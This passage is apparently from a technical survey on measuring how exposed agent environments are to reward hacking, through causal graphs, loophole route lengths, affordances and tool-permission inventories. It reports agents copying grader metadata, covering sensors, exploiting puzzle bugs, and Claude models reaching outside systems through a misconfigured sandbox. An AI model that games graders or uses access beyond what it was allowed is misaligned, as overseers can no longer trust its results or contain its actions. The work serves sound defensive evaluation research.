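Only the omission in Riverraid was harmless. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and it left out the true reward, which was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and this raised their score because they earned points for each checkpoint they passed. In the epidemic simulator, the proxy left out political cost, and pursuing the proxy made that cost worse. Larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see many signs of infection, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but would probably have been unpopular. An omission therefore matters only if pursuing the proxy makes the omitted value worse,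 which step 5 of the procedure checks.

Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards across runs. The most highly correlated pairs showed no reward hacking. The only negatively correlated pair, which replaced commute time with speed, showed the most hacking. But hacking also occurred for several pairs with a clear positive correlation, so a positive correlation does not rule it out either.

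### Who decides what is valued

The fourth step of the procedure depends on whose values the experimenter includes. In the blood glucose simulator, larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the position of a patient with little money, for whom the true reward is the expected cost of treatment. At about $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. A wealthier patient might care only about the health risk, in which case the proxy reward omits nothing and the count falls from 1 to 0, even though the simulator and the proxy reward are unchanged.

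Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, list the designer, the user and others affected by the agent's behaviour as people whose values might count. They draw on a result from economics that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on each person's assessment of their own interests. Someone has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and the outcome will conflict with some people's values. Even the stated purpose of a system may be disputed. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses models that predict where crime is most likely to occur, and describes this prediction as a proxy for a "purported" true objective.

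The designer is a poor choice as the only judge of what people value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that designers may leave something out of a reward because they didn't think of it, decided it wasn't worth the effort, lack a technique for including it, or plan to add it later. A designer can easily list what was left out for the last three reasons. But a designer who forgot about the vases when writing the reward will probably forget them again when listing what people value.

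It is better to have several people, including some who would live with the results, independently mark the variables they care about. The experimenter can then report the range of counts. If someone in the cleaning robot's building wants the door to stay shut, the number of valued unconstrained variables rises from 2 to 3, but the coupled count stays at 2 because the robot gains nothing by opening the door. Disagreement about whether a variable matters changes the final count only if that variable is coupled.

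The lists should be complete before any agent runs. After seeing an agent break a vase, people will say they valued it, and a count that includes the vase for that reason is not a prediction.

### File systems and web browsers

The count of nine variables for the robot's room comes from a list its designer wrote. No such list exists for a file system or a web browser, and an agent can add variables to either one by creating a file or opening a tab.

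For a file system, the experimenter can start by comparing copies from before and after many varied runs to see what agents change. The resulting count is a minimum, since another agent might change something else. To find which files affect the reward, the experimenter can log what the grader opens. A file can also affect the reward indirectly, for instance if it holds settings that the agent's program loads during grading. Altering the file and rerunning the grader will often reveal such an effect.

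Counting every file separately would make the count as arbitrary as a state count, because a folder of 3,000 photographs could be 3,000 variables or one. A reasonable rule is to group files that the same person would miss for the same reason. Even in the robot's room, splitting the position into a row and a column would raise the count of unconstrained variables from 4 to 5. The coupled count would stay the same, because nobody values the row or the column.

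Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests on a computer with an almost full disk. The grader opens only the program and the tests. A folder of old backups is unconstrained, the agent can delete it, and its owner values it. Deleting it is also the quickest way to free the space that the program needs, so the folder is coupled. On a half-empty disk the same folder would be safe, much like a single vase in the robot's room. To check for coupling, the experimenter can make the folder read-only and see whether the agent then scores lower or needs more steps. (This shows only what one agent gains, whereas in the robot's room we can work out the best possible route.)

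Web browsers are harder because much of the relevant state is on other people's servers. Open tabs, cookies and downloads are easy to record, but sent messages, orders and account settings are not. The cleanest solution is simulated websites with databases the experimenter can copy before and after each run. On live sites, the experimenter can log every request that submits data, but the log won't show everything that changed as a result.

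*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures how many bits of information a proxy reward contains about what the designer wants, which requires no list of state variables. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an impractically large number of bits about what the designer wants, while an agent that acts at random is safe.

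In a simple case, the number of bits is a count of variables. If a designer is equally likely to care or not care about each of nine variables, and the proxy determines the answer for five of them, the proxy contains 5 bits. In general, computing the number requires the probability of each possible set of preferences, which nobody knows for real software. An upper limit is easier to find. A designer who conveys preferences only by answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions can provide at most 1,000 bits, however large the file system is.

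## Measuring causal depth between actions and reward

An experimenter can tell exploitable variables, such as the cleaning robot's camera, from harmless ones by drawing a graph of how each action affects the reward. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. Causal depth is the number of arrows on the path from an action to the reward it produces.

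Greater depth might mean more loopholes because each variable between the action and the reward is another place where the agent could interfere. *MONA* also argues that longer tasks are harder to oversee, since the agent has more chances to tamper with oversight tools and to reach situations people don't know well.

### Drawing the graph

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses graphs called causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent gains by interfering with its own reward. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence. Dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it makes a decision, so they don't count towards depth.

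Drawing a simple version takes four steps:

1. List the variables, including those that belong to the grader.
2. Draw an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first can change the second while all the others stay fixed.
3. Add the agent's actions and the proxy reward.
4. Mark the variables that the designer values.

For the cleaning robot, this gives the following graph. It shows each variable once, whereas a full causal influence diagram would repeat every variable at each time step.

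```
move --> position --> dirt --> camera reading --> reward
             |          ^             ^
             v          |             |
           vases     vacuum     camera state <-- cover camera

toggle door --> door
```

The intended route from action to reward has four links. Moving changes the robot's position, which affects the dirt because the robot can only vacuum the cell under it. The dirt affects the camera reading, which affects the reward. Covering the camera creates a loophole with three links, from the action to the camera's state, then to the reading and the reward. The loophole joins the intended route at the camera reading, after the dirt, so the reward can rise while the corners stay dirty.

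The graph therefore offers a test for loopholes of this kind. If every path from an action to the reward passes through something the designer values, the agent can't raise the reward without affecting that thing. A reward for reaching markers on a racetrack passes the test if the agent can reach them only by driving the course. CoastRunners fails because the boat could hit targets without making progress in the race. Putting the robot's camera behind glass removes the arrow from "cover camera" to the camera state, so every remaining path passes through the dirt.

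Everitt and colleagues point out that an arrow in such a diagram means only that one variable can affect another, so the diagram can rule out a reason for the agent to influence something but can't prove that it has one. An agent can still harm something it has no reason to influence. No path leads from the vases to the reward, so the robot gains nothing from a broken vase itself, yet the fastest route still breaks at least one.

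The test also depends on which arrows the experimenter leaves out. Everitt and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. An experimenter who overlooked the arrow for this influence would wrongly rule out a reason to tamper.

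### Why the number of links is a weak measure

The number of links depends on how finely the experimenter divides the variables. Splitting the camera reading into an image and a count of dirty corners would make both of the robot's routes one link longer. The difference in length between the routes also depends on where we start counting. Vacuuming and covering the camera are both three links from the reward, and the intended route has four only because we count from the moves before vacuuming.

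Everitt and colleagues' diagrams show the same problem. In one of their gridworlds, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can push a real diamond there or visit a tile that adds fake diamonds to its view. On the intended path, pushing a diamond changes the state of the world, which changes the observation and then the reward. On the tampering path, visiting the tile changes how the observation relates to the world, which also changes the observation and then the reward. Both paths have three links because the diagram puts the positions of the agent and the diamonds into a single node. Splitting that node would make the intended path longer without changing the environment.

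### Depth, delay and length

Causal depth is easy to confuse with measures of time. Episode length is how long a run lasts, and the experimenter often sets it. The number of task steps is how many actions the agent needs to complete the task. Reward delay is the time between an action and its effect on the reward.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "depth" to mean the number of time steps between a highly influential action and its outcome. According to the survey, researchers have no agreed way to diagnose delayed effects.

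Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, propose a precise measure of delay, the credit assignment length. In a given situation, it is the smallest number of steps after which a best action has earned more total reward than any worse one. The length for a whole task is the longest such wait during an optimal run. (If several policies are optimal, it is the smallest of their values.)

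A task that gives reward only at the end of T steps has a credit assignment length of T. But a long episode can have a short delay between action and reward. In the Passive T-Maze, a test environment that Ni and colleagues designed, episodes last up to 1,500 steps and the agent has to remember something from the beginning, yet the credit assignment length is 1.

The robot's room also has a credit assignment length of 1, because covering the camera immediately gives a reward of 4 and every other first action gives none. With the camera behind glass, the length is 5, because the robot needs four moves and one vacuuming action to get the reward for the first clean corner. The table shows how the measures differ and what happens to them on a larger grid.

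| Measure | Cleaning, 5 by 5 grid | Cleaning, 11 by 11 grid | Covering the camera, either grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal depth (links) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Steps until the reward first rises | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Actions needed for the full reward | 20 | 44 | 1 |

There is little evidence that delay affects lost reward. Changing the weight on later rewards had almost no effect on it in Karwowski and colleagues' random environments.

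### How much shorter the loophole is

The last row of the table suggests that a more promising measure is how much shorter the shortest unintended route is than the intended one. For the robot, the unintended route takes 1 action and the intended route takes 20, a difference of 19 and a ratio of 0.05. If the task includes sparing the vases, the intended route takes 22 actions. Breaking a vase then saves 2 actions and covering the camera saves 21, so the measure ranks covering the camera as much more tempting.

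The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives comparable figures for the log-search task in which o3 copied identifiers from the grader's metadata. An honest solution takes roughly eight tool calls to read the log, filter it, remove duplicates and write the result. The shortcut took two calls, a ratio of 0.25. When the researcher removed the metadata folder, the same agent solved the task honestly.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured token use on much longer tasks, with 1,300 runs across 13 combinations of model and agent software and 20 programming projects. Attempted exploits used between 0.05 and 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. None of these attempts earned any reward, so these ratios apply only to trying an exploit, not to completing one that works.

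Token counts probably also exaggerate the difference in length. Desai and colleagues explain that most tokens come from resending the accumulated conversation to the model with every call. If the total grows with the square of the number of calls, their range corresponds to about 0.2 to 0.7 times as many calls. Some exploit attempts still took more than 30 steps.

An unintended route can also be longer than the intended one. In *MONA*'s Camera Dropbox, blocking the camera and then delivering several boxes takes more steps than delivering one box as intended. In the diamond world, filling the view with fake diamonds requires four visits to the special tile and then a trip to the goal area, while delivering the real diamond requires only stepping up and then moving right. In both cases the longer route yields more proxy reward, so experimenters should report each route's proxy reward as well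 as its length.

Counting steps can also miss differences in effort. In another *MONA* environment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, and its reward depends partly on whether the code passes those tests. The model can exploit this by writing correct tests that are trivial to pass. The honest route and the exploit both take two steps, but the exploit makes the second step much easier.

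A more serious weakness is that the experimenter can measure only the routes that someone has found. An undiscovered loophole may be shorter than all the known ones, so the true difference may be larger than the measured one, and an environment that nobody has examined will look safe. For a small grid, a program can search all sequences of one action, then two, and so on, until it finds one that earns the full proxy reward without the intended result. In the robot's room, it would find the camera loophole while searching single actions. But this method requires the true reward to be written down and the number of sequences to be manageable, and an agent that writes its own commands has too many possible sequences to search.

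The difference in length also doesn't measure how many loopholes an environment has. Enlarging the robot's grid from 5 by 5 to 11 by 11 raises the difference from 19 actions to 43, but the camera is still the only way to fake a clean room. If the measure predicts anything, it should be the exploit rate.

### Experiments with longer tasks and longer shortcuts

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary causal depth while keeping the number of loopholes fixed. The closest experiments vary the length of the task or of the shortcut.

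*Reward Hacking Benchmark* links tasks into chains, where each task needs the output of the previous one. In a chain of three log tasks, for example, the agent finds an unusual time window, extracts the identifiers in it, and matches them to stored records. The grader recomputes the intermediate results, so a file that only looks right will not pass. Each of the 13 models attempted five chains at each length from one to seven tasks.

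Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or dipped slightly. Thaman attributes the jump to the content of the fifth task. In the first four tasks of each family, agents can check their own work, for instance by counting records. The fifth is the first task graded on something the agent can't see, such as hidden data or a memory limit that only the grader measures. Chain length is therefore confounded with whether the agent can verify its work.

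The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. The agent can't check the sixth task either, so we might expect a further rise in chains of six. Chains built from the benchmark's small calibration tasks, which have no special fifth step, showed a similar overall trend at lower rates, which suggests that length matters too. Each extra task also adds its own files and checks, and possibly its own loopholes.

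The result also rests on few cases. The average exploit rate for chains of five was 8.1 percent, or about five of 65 chains (13 models with five chains each). Moving the uncheckable task to the second position would help separate the two explanations, because the jump in exploit rate should move with it if verification is the cause.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* controls the number of loopholes better, since its difficulty experiment offers the same two at every level. One is a bug in the Tower of Hanoi that lets the agent put a larger disk on a smaller one. Without exploiting it, the agent needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves to solve the puzzle with n disks. The bug reduces the minimum to 2n − 1 if the final stack must still be in the right order.

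| Disks | Honest moves | Moves with the bug | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 31 | 9 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 127 | 13 | 0.10 |

The bug thus saves far more moves as the puzzle gets harder, and hacking rose with difficulty for most models and games, as the route-length measure predicts. But the other planted loophole, a file that lists the optimal moves, saves an agent only the reasoning, because copying them takes as many moves as perfect honest play. In Wordle, the harder settings cut the allowed guesses from six to two, so the honest game gets shorter. The agent's chance of succeeding honestly may therefore matter more than the number of steps.

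The experiment that hid Wordle's solution file lengthened the shortcut instead. It used one loophole throughout, with 30 runs for each model at each level of difficulty. Models hacked less as the shortcut got longer, which again fits the route-length measure, but they may also have hacked less because a well-hidden file is harder to notice.

Evidence from larger programming tasks is harder to interpret. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between how well agents' programs do on tests the agents can see and on tests they can't, and treats this gap as a sign of reward hacking. The gap grew with the number of lines in the reference solution. *SpecBench* attributes this mainly to the growing number of ways the parts of a program can combine, rather than to the difficulty of any one part. If that is right, longer tasks also offered more opportunities to hack. The gap was larger for less capable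 models, so some of it may come from unintentional bugs that the visible tests missed.

### When the reward pays for intermediate steps

Designers often reward progress towards a goal because an agent learns faster when it doesn't have to wait for the final result. A deeper causal chain has more intermediate steps to reward, and the agent may settle on one of them and never reach the goal.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable to this:

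- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states lead towards high rewards and are easy to revisit, but pay well below average themselves.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

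Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes about 102 steps per cycle and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy reward in the instrumental state is 5 instead of −1. Moving on earns 105 per cycle, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there, and its true reward averages −1 per step, the lowest possible.

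A proxy reward much lower than 5 for the instrumental state would be enough, because staying there yields more proxy reward than moving on whenever that value exceeds εM / (1 + ε), which is 0.99 here. The true reward for that state is −1, so an error of about 2 percent of the final reward makes the worst policy under the true reward the best one under the proxy.

The paper's first theorem covers proxies that mix the true reward with a state's value, which is the reward the agent can expect from that state onward. However small the share of value, the best policy for the proxy earns a true reward of −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their three-state example and leave a general theorem to future work.

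Designers can also introduce this error without meaning to reward progress. Many systems learn a reward from people's choices between examples of behaviour, and people tend to prefer behaviour they expect to lead to good outcomes. Marklund and colleagues show that when people choose this way, for a simple kind of comparison, a standard learning method treats a state's value as its reward.

They cite an agent with a learned reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which had to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The agent could complete the level only once, because doing so ended the game, but it could stay at the top of the ladder indefinitely, and it did. They also mention CoastRunners, where designers specified rewards for intermediate targets by hand.

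Two versions of the cleaning robot's room show why depth alone doesn't reveal this problem. In both, the camera is behind glass, and dirt returns to each corner about 100 steps after the robot cleans it. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step the robot spends in a dirty corner. Under the original reward, which gives 1 point per step for each clean corner, the bonus is too small to stop the robot cleaning. If the robot instead earns a single point each time it cleans a corner, moving on to the next one means giving up four steps of bonus, or 2 points, to gain 1. The robot earns more by driving to the nearest corner and staying there without cleaning it. Both versions have the same causal graph, but only the second makes the final reward rare enough for the bonus to outweigh it.

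## Counting affordances, tools and permissions

A causal graph shows only the routes to reward that someone thought to draw. An experimenter can instead count what the agent can do, without knowing any of these routes. Basic actions are a poor unit for this count. The cleaning robot's "up" and "cover the camera" each count as one action, although the first moves it by one cell and the second disables the sensor its reward depends on.

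### From psychology to a formal definition

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for an action that an environment makes possible for a particular creature. Water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a definition for reinforcement learning.

Their definition starts from an intent, which is the result that an action should have. For each state, the intent gives the desired probabilities of the possible next states. An affordance is a pair of state and action for which the real result is close enough to the intended one:

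d(I_a(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε.

Here I_a(s) is the intended distribution for action a in state s, P(· | s, a) is the real one, and ε is the tolerance. The distance d is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose the intent of each of the cleaning robot's four moves is to change its position. The grid has 25 × 4 = 100 cell-move pairs. The robot drives into a wall in 20 of them, so the other 80 are affordances. An affordance does not have to be useful. In an example from Khetarpal and colleagues, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who is about to go to bed.

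A strict tolerance can hide loopholes. If covering the camera worked on 10 percent of attempts, its distance from certain success would be 0.9, and most tolerances would exclude it. Yet a robot that tried 20 times would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. It is therefore better to let an affordance include repeated attempts and longer sequences of actions.

Khetarpal and other co-authors extended the definition to such sequences in 2021. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues extend it from a single task to many related ones. They distinguish intents that make sense only for one task, such as stacking a red block on a blue one, from those a robot can achieve whatever its task, such as picking up a block with nothing on top. The second kind suits a measure of the environment better, because the list of them stays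 the same when the designer changes the reward.

### Why effects are a better unit, and who lists them

At the start, the cleaning robot can cause eight effects besides moving around. It can clean any of the four corners, break either vase, change the door's state and cover the camera. Each effect counts once, however many steps it takes.

| Version of the room | Basic actions | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
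| Original | 8 | 8 |
| With four diagonal moves | 12 | 8 |
| With 100 buttons that do nothing | 108 | 8 |
| Camera behind glass | 7 | 7 |
| Without "toggle the door" | 7 | 7 |

Changing the controls without giving the robot anything new to do can change the action count but not the effect count. The effect count still doesn't distinguish the camera from the door.

The more serious problem is that someone has to write the list of effects. Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledge that their method starts with intents and derives the affordances from them. An experimenter who never thought of covering the camera would count seven effects, whether or not the camera was behind glass. Another might list all 15 combinations of clean corners instead of the four individual corners, which raises the total from 8 to 19.

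The list is more useful for finding loopholes if it also includes effects on what the grader observes and on what the agent knows. An example of the first is "the camera shows no dirt", and anyone looking for ways to achieve it will quickly think of using the lens cover. An example of the second is learning the answers from a file.

Affordances also depend on the agent, as in Gibson's example of the fish. A language model that can write working attack code has more affordances in a given sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) than one that can't. Permissions don't depend on the agent's skill, so they are easier to compare across environments.

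### Tools, operations and permissions

For an agent built on a language model, the experimenter can count tools first, then the operations they allow, then permissions.

**Tools** are functions that an agent can call by name. Many agents get them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to agents. As *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) explains, the software that runs the agent sends each server a "tools/list" request and gets back a description of every tool. These descriptions are easy to count, but the count depends on how developers split or combined the functions.

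**Operations** are the things each tool can do. A file tool that can read, edit and delete is one tool with three operations.

**Permissions** can be listed in a table with a row for each resource and columns for read, write, execute and send. *AgentBound* (2025), a system for restricting MCP servers, shows how specific the entries should be. A general capability such as reading files becomes a permission only when someone ties it to a particular folder, and network access requires an exact address.

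Suppose two coding agents must each write a program that passes the same set of tests. The first agent has twelve narrow tools. Four read the task folder, five change files in it, two run the program against the tests, and one submits the result. The second has a single tool, a command shell that runs as administrator on a computer with open internet access. The table lists each agent's permissions.

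| Resource | Twelve narrow tools | One administrator shell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task folder | read, write, execute | read, write, execute |
| Test folder | execute | read, write, execute |
| Scoring folder | none | read, write, execute |
| System folders | none | read, write, execute |
| Other users' files | none | read, write, execute |
| Submission page | send | send |
| Rest of the internet | none | read, send |
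| Total permissions | 5 | 18 |

The first environment has 12 tools and 5 permissions, while the shell environment has 1 tool and 18 permissions. If a developer merged the twelve tools into one with a menu of twelve options, the tool count would fall to 1, but the agent would still have 12 operations and 5 permissions. The shell has no definite number of operations, because it can run every program on the computer and any that the agent writes.

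The size of the gap depends on how finely we divide the rows. Listing 30 other users separately would raise the shell agent's total from 18 to 105 and leave the other agent's at 5. Dividing the rows differently can't reverse the order here, because the shell agent has every permission the other agent has. It can reverse the order when each agent has a permission the other lacks. A reasonable rule is to give a resource its own row if the same operation would have different consequences on it than on other resources, and always to keep the tests and scoring code separate from everything else.

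Permissions can also vary while the tool count stays the same, as they did across the three security policies in *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026). *Permission Denied* tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under each policy. The loosest policy gave the agent administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and permission to write to any file. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also made most folders read-only and limited the network to 205 approved domains.

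### Tools that add to the list

An agent with a shell or a code runner can write new tools, so it has no fixed number of tools. But a program it writes normally has only the permissions of the process that runs it, so the experimenter can report the number of tools as "open-ended" and still complete the permission table.

Outside servers can also add tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that almost all software for connecting agents to MCP servers enables a server's new tools without asking the user. A tool count therefore needs a date or a fixed version of each server.

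**Memory** is a resource with read and write permissions. The inventory should record whether it persists after an episode ends, because an agent that can save a shortcut in one episode can use it in the next. The episodes are then no longer independent samples for estimating the exploit rate.

**Network access** usually needs several rows. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training sandboxes whose rules allow or block each request by its host, path and type. Allowing a whole site that distributes software packages can let an agent download the corrected version of the code it is supposed to fix, so the rules block the task's own code and copies of it before they allow the rest of the site. Read-only access can also leak information, because an agent can put data in the address it requests.

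*Avalon-M1* also allows different rules for setting up the task, running the agent and grading the result, so each phase needs its own table. If a program the agent started is still running when grading begins, it may be able to use that phase's broader access. *RecreationWorld* (2026), which builds environments for agents that operate computers, prevents this by stopping the agent's processes and freezing its files before grading.

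**Other agents** can give an agent indirect access to more permissions. The agent with twelve narrow tools may be able to use all 18 permissions in the table if it can send instructions to the agent with the shell. The inventory should list these indirect permissions separately, because they depend on the other agent carrying out the instructions.

### Declared and actual permissions

Declared permissions are the ones listed in prompts, settings or documents. Actual permissions are the ones that work when the agent tries to use them. These can differ, as in the example with twelve narrow tools, where two of the tools run a program that the agent wrote. If they run it as administrator, the program can do whatever the shell could, and the agent has 18 actual permissions instead of 5.

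In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest incident dates from January, but neither company knew the connection was open until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. A permission table would have shown no declared permissions for the internet and two actual ones, read and send.

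Anthropic also had difficulty establishing afterwards which runs had been connected to the internet. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group with internet access. A second search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar severity.

*SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) reports two smaller mismatches in tests of coding agents. In one, a comment in a grader's code described a sandbox that didn't exist. In the other, the sandbox blocked access to protected files only from the shell and the programs it started. The agent's separate file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, which the original check missed because it tried to read the files only through the shell. Hickey reviewed 278 runs from one experiment and found that no agent had pointed the file tool at a protected location.

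### Checking the real inventory

An experimenter can find the actual permissions in four steps:

1. Write down the declared permissions for each phase of a run.
2. Before the run, test every cell of the table from the agent's own account, using each of its tools.
3. During the run, log the files, programs and network addresses that the agent touches.
4. Compare the results with the declared list. Add permissions that work but aren't on it, and remove those that don't work.

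The second step should include cells the list leaves empty. Davidovich and colleagues use three kinds of test. Direct tests attempt a forbidden operation, adversarial tests try to get around the restriction (for example, by starting one shell inside another), and enablement tests confirm that permitted operations still work. If a required test fails, the researchers discard the sandbox and start a new one.

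According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape from the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

Under the same guidance, partners should confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to succeed. This check matters for any experiment that varies permissions. Under the strictest policy in *Permission Denied*, 7 of the 89 tasks became impossible, some because they required installing software in a folder that the policy made read-only. Comparing exploit rates on such tasks would confuse the effect of fewer permissions with the effect of having no honest solution.

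Running a tool is a stronger check than reading its code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The code scanner flagged only the two servers written in Python, the only language it could analyze. Running the servers in a sandbox and logging their system calls flagged all nine.

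That result is weaker than it looks because the test included no safe servers, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Five of the servers also got the same risk score, so the monitor may have recorded mainly what any server of that type does when it starts.

Even a careful check gives only a minimum, because testing finds only the permissions that someone thought to try.

### Published tool counts

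Recent benchmarks often publish the number of tools, but they count different things. *MCP-Bench* (2025), *MCPVerse* (2025), *LiveMCPBench* (2025) and *MCP-Atlas* (2026) test agents with existing MCP servers, while *Agent World Model* (2026) generates artificial environments. *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) groups tools into 804 environments according to how agents combined them in recorded runs, some from the Toucan-1.5M collection. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counts the tools that developers have published for anyone to use.

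| Source | Tools | What the number covers | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MCP-Bench* | 250 | 28 servers with 1 to 35 tools each | 8.9 per server |
| *MCPVerse* | over 552 | 65 servers | 8.5 per server |
| *LiveMCPBench* | 527 | 70 servers | 7.5 per server |
| *MCP-Atlas* | 220 | Distinct tools on 36 servers | 6.1 per server |
| *Agent World Model* | 35,062 | 1,000 generated environments | 35.1 per environment |
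| Toucan-1.5M, as described by Dong and colleagues | over 2,000 | 495 servers | about 4 per server |
| Stein | 177,436 | Public tools created from November 2024 to February 2026 | not applicable |

The number reported for a single collection depends on whether tools or interfaces are counted. *C-World* (2026) lists the older collection ToolBench as having 3,451 tools, while Dong and colleagues describe it as covering 16,464 interfaces. The counts also change over time, and *MCPVerse* warns that providers may add or withdraw tools.

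The smallest collection in the table, *MCP-Atlas*, may give agents some of the broadest powers. It has only 220 tools, but some of its servers run code or commands. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, left out command shells when they collected tools from recorded coding runs. A collection without shells could therefore have far more tools than *MCP-Atlas* but narrower permissions, as in the example of the two coding agents.

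Stein's classification is closer to a count of operations. It separates tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something outside the agent. The last group's share of use rose from 27 percent in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools such as those that control a browser or a computer. Stein estimates use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent called the tool. To fill in permission tables for these collections, researchers would have to run the servers and test what each can reach.

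### What a formal inventory records and misses

Software companies often publish a "bill of materials" that lists the components of a program. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a similar document for what an agent may do. The document records each tool's source, permissions, side effects and risk level, along with the agent's memory, login credentials, network access and links to other agents. It also records which actions need human approval and what the system logs.

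Dutta and Moharir filled in the document for 13 open-source agents. They then made 33 changes to the entries, such as adding a tool, widening a permission or turning off logging, and their software identified all 33 correctly. This shows that the format makes declared changes easy to spot, but the software only compares declarations, so it can't detect a change that nobody declared. An AgentRiskBOM based on the prompts in Anthropic's tests would have recorded no internet access.

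The document also includes a risk score, which uses the risk level of the most dangerous tool rather than the number of tools, so adding ten more tools of the same level would not by itself change the score. When Dutta and Moharir scored the agents with a second formula, the rankings were similar, but only 46 percent of the agents got the same risk label.

The most important omission for research on reward loopholes is the grader. None of the main groups of fields covers the tests, the scoring code or the reward, so an experimenter would have to add these as resources and record both the declared and actual permissions for each.

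Some proposals enforce the inventory as well as record it. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), each permission is a digital token that names a tool, the inputs it may receive, the type of operation and an expiry time. Software checks the token before every call. This makes actual permissions match the declared ones more closely, but only for calls that go through the check. In Hickey's tests, the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox meant to restrict it.

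## Tool combinations, and whether tool and permission counts predict loopholes

An inventory of tools and permissions describes what an agent can do with a single call, but agents also combine tools. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends web requests. Each passes its own security check, but together they let an agent send an internal document to an outside server.

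### Counting the chains

A tool chain is a sequence of tool calls in which each call after the first uses the output of the one before. Twelve tools allow 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 sequences of three calls, if a tool may appear more than once. Most of these are not chains, because one tool often can't use another's output. If only two other tools can use each tool's output, 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 chains remain. With five calls, there are 248,832 sequences and 192 chains.

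The count therefore depends on a graph with a node for each tool and an arrow from tool A to tool B wherever A can feed B. Building it takes four steps:

1. For each tool, write down what it takes in, what it returns and what it changes.
2. Draw an arrow from A to B if B can use what A returns, or if B reads something that A changes.
3. Run agents on varied tasks, and add an arrow whenever a value from A's output turns up in a later call to B.
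4. Count the paths. For chains of three, multiply each tool's incoming arrows by its outgoing arrows and add up the results.

The third step matters because a language model passes outputs between the tools and can rewrite almost any output to suit another tool. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a broad rule to connect skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and procedures that an agent can call on. It draws an arrow from one skill to another if the first skill's output affects the second skill's input, the agent's decision to use the second skill, or the agent's judgement of it. The same two skills can be connected in one task and independent in another, so a chain count depends on the task as well as the set of tools.

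For example, suppose that in the coding agent with twelve narrow tools, anything the four reading tools return can feed any of the five editing tools, any edit can feed the two test runners or the submission tool, and test results can feed further edits.

```
4 readers --> 5 editors <--> 2 test runners
                  |
                  v
             1 submitter
```

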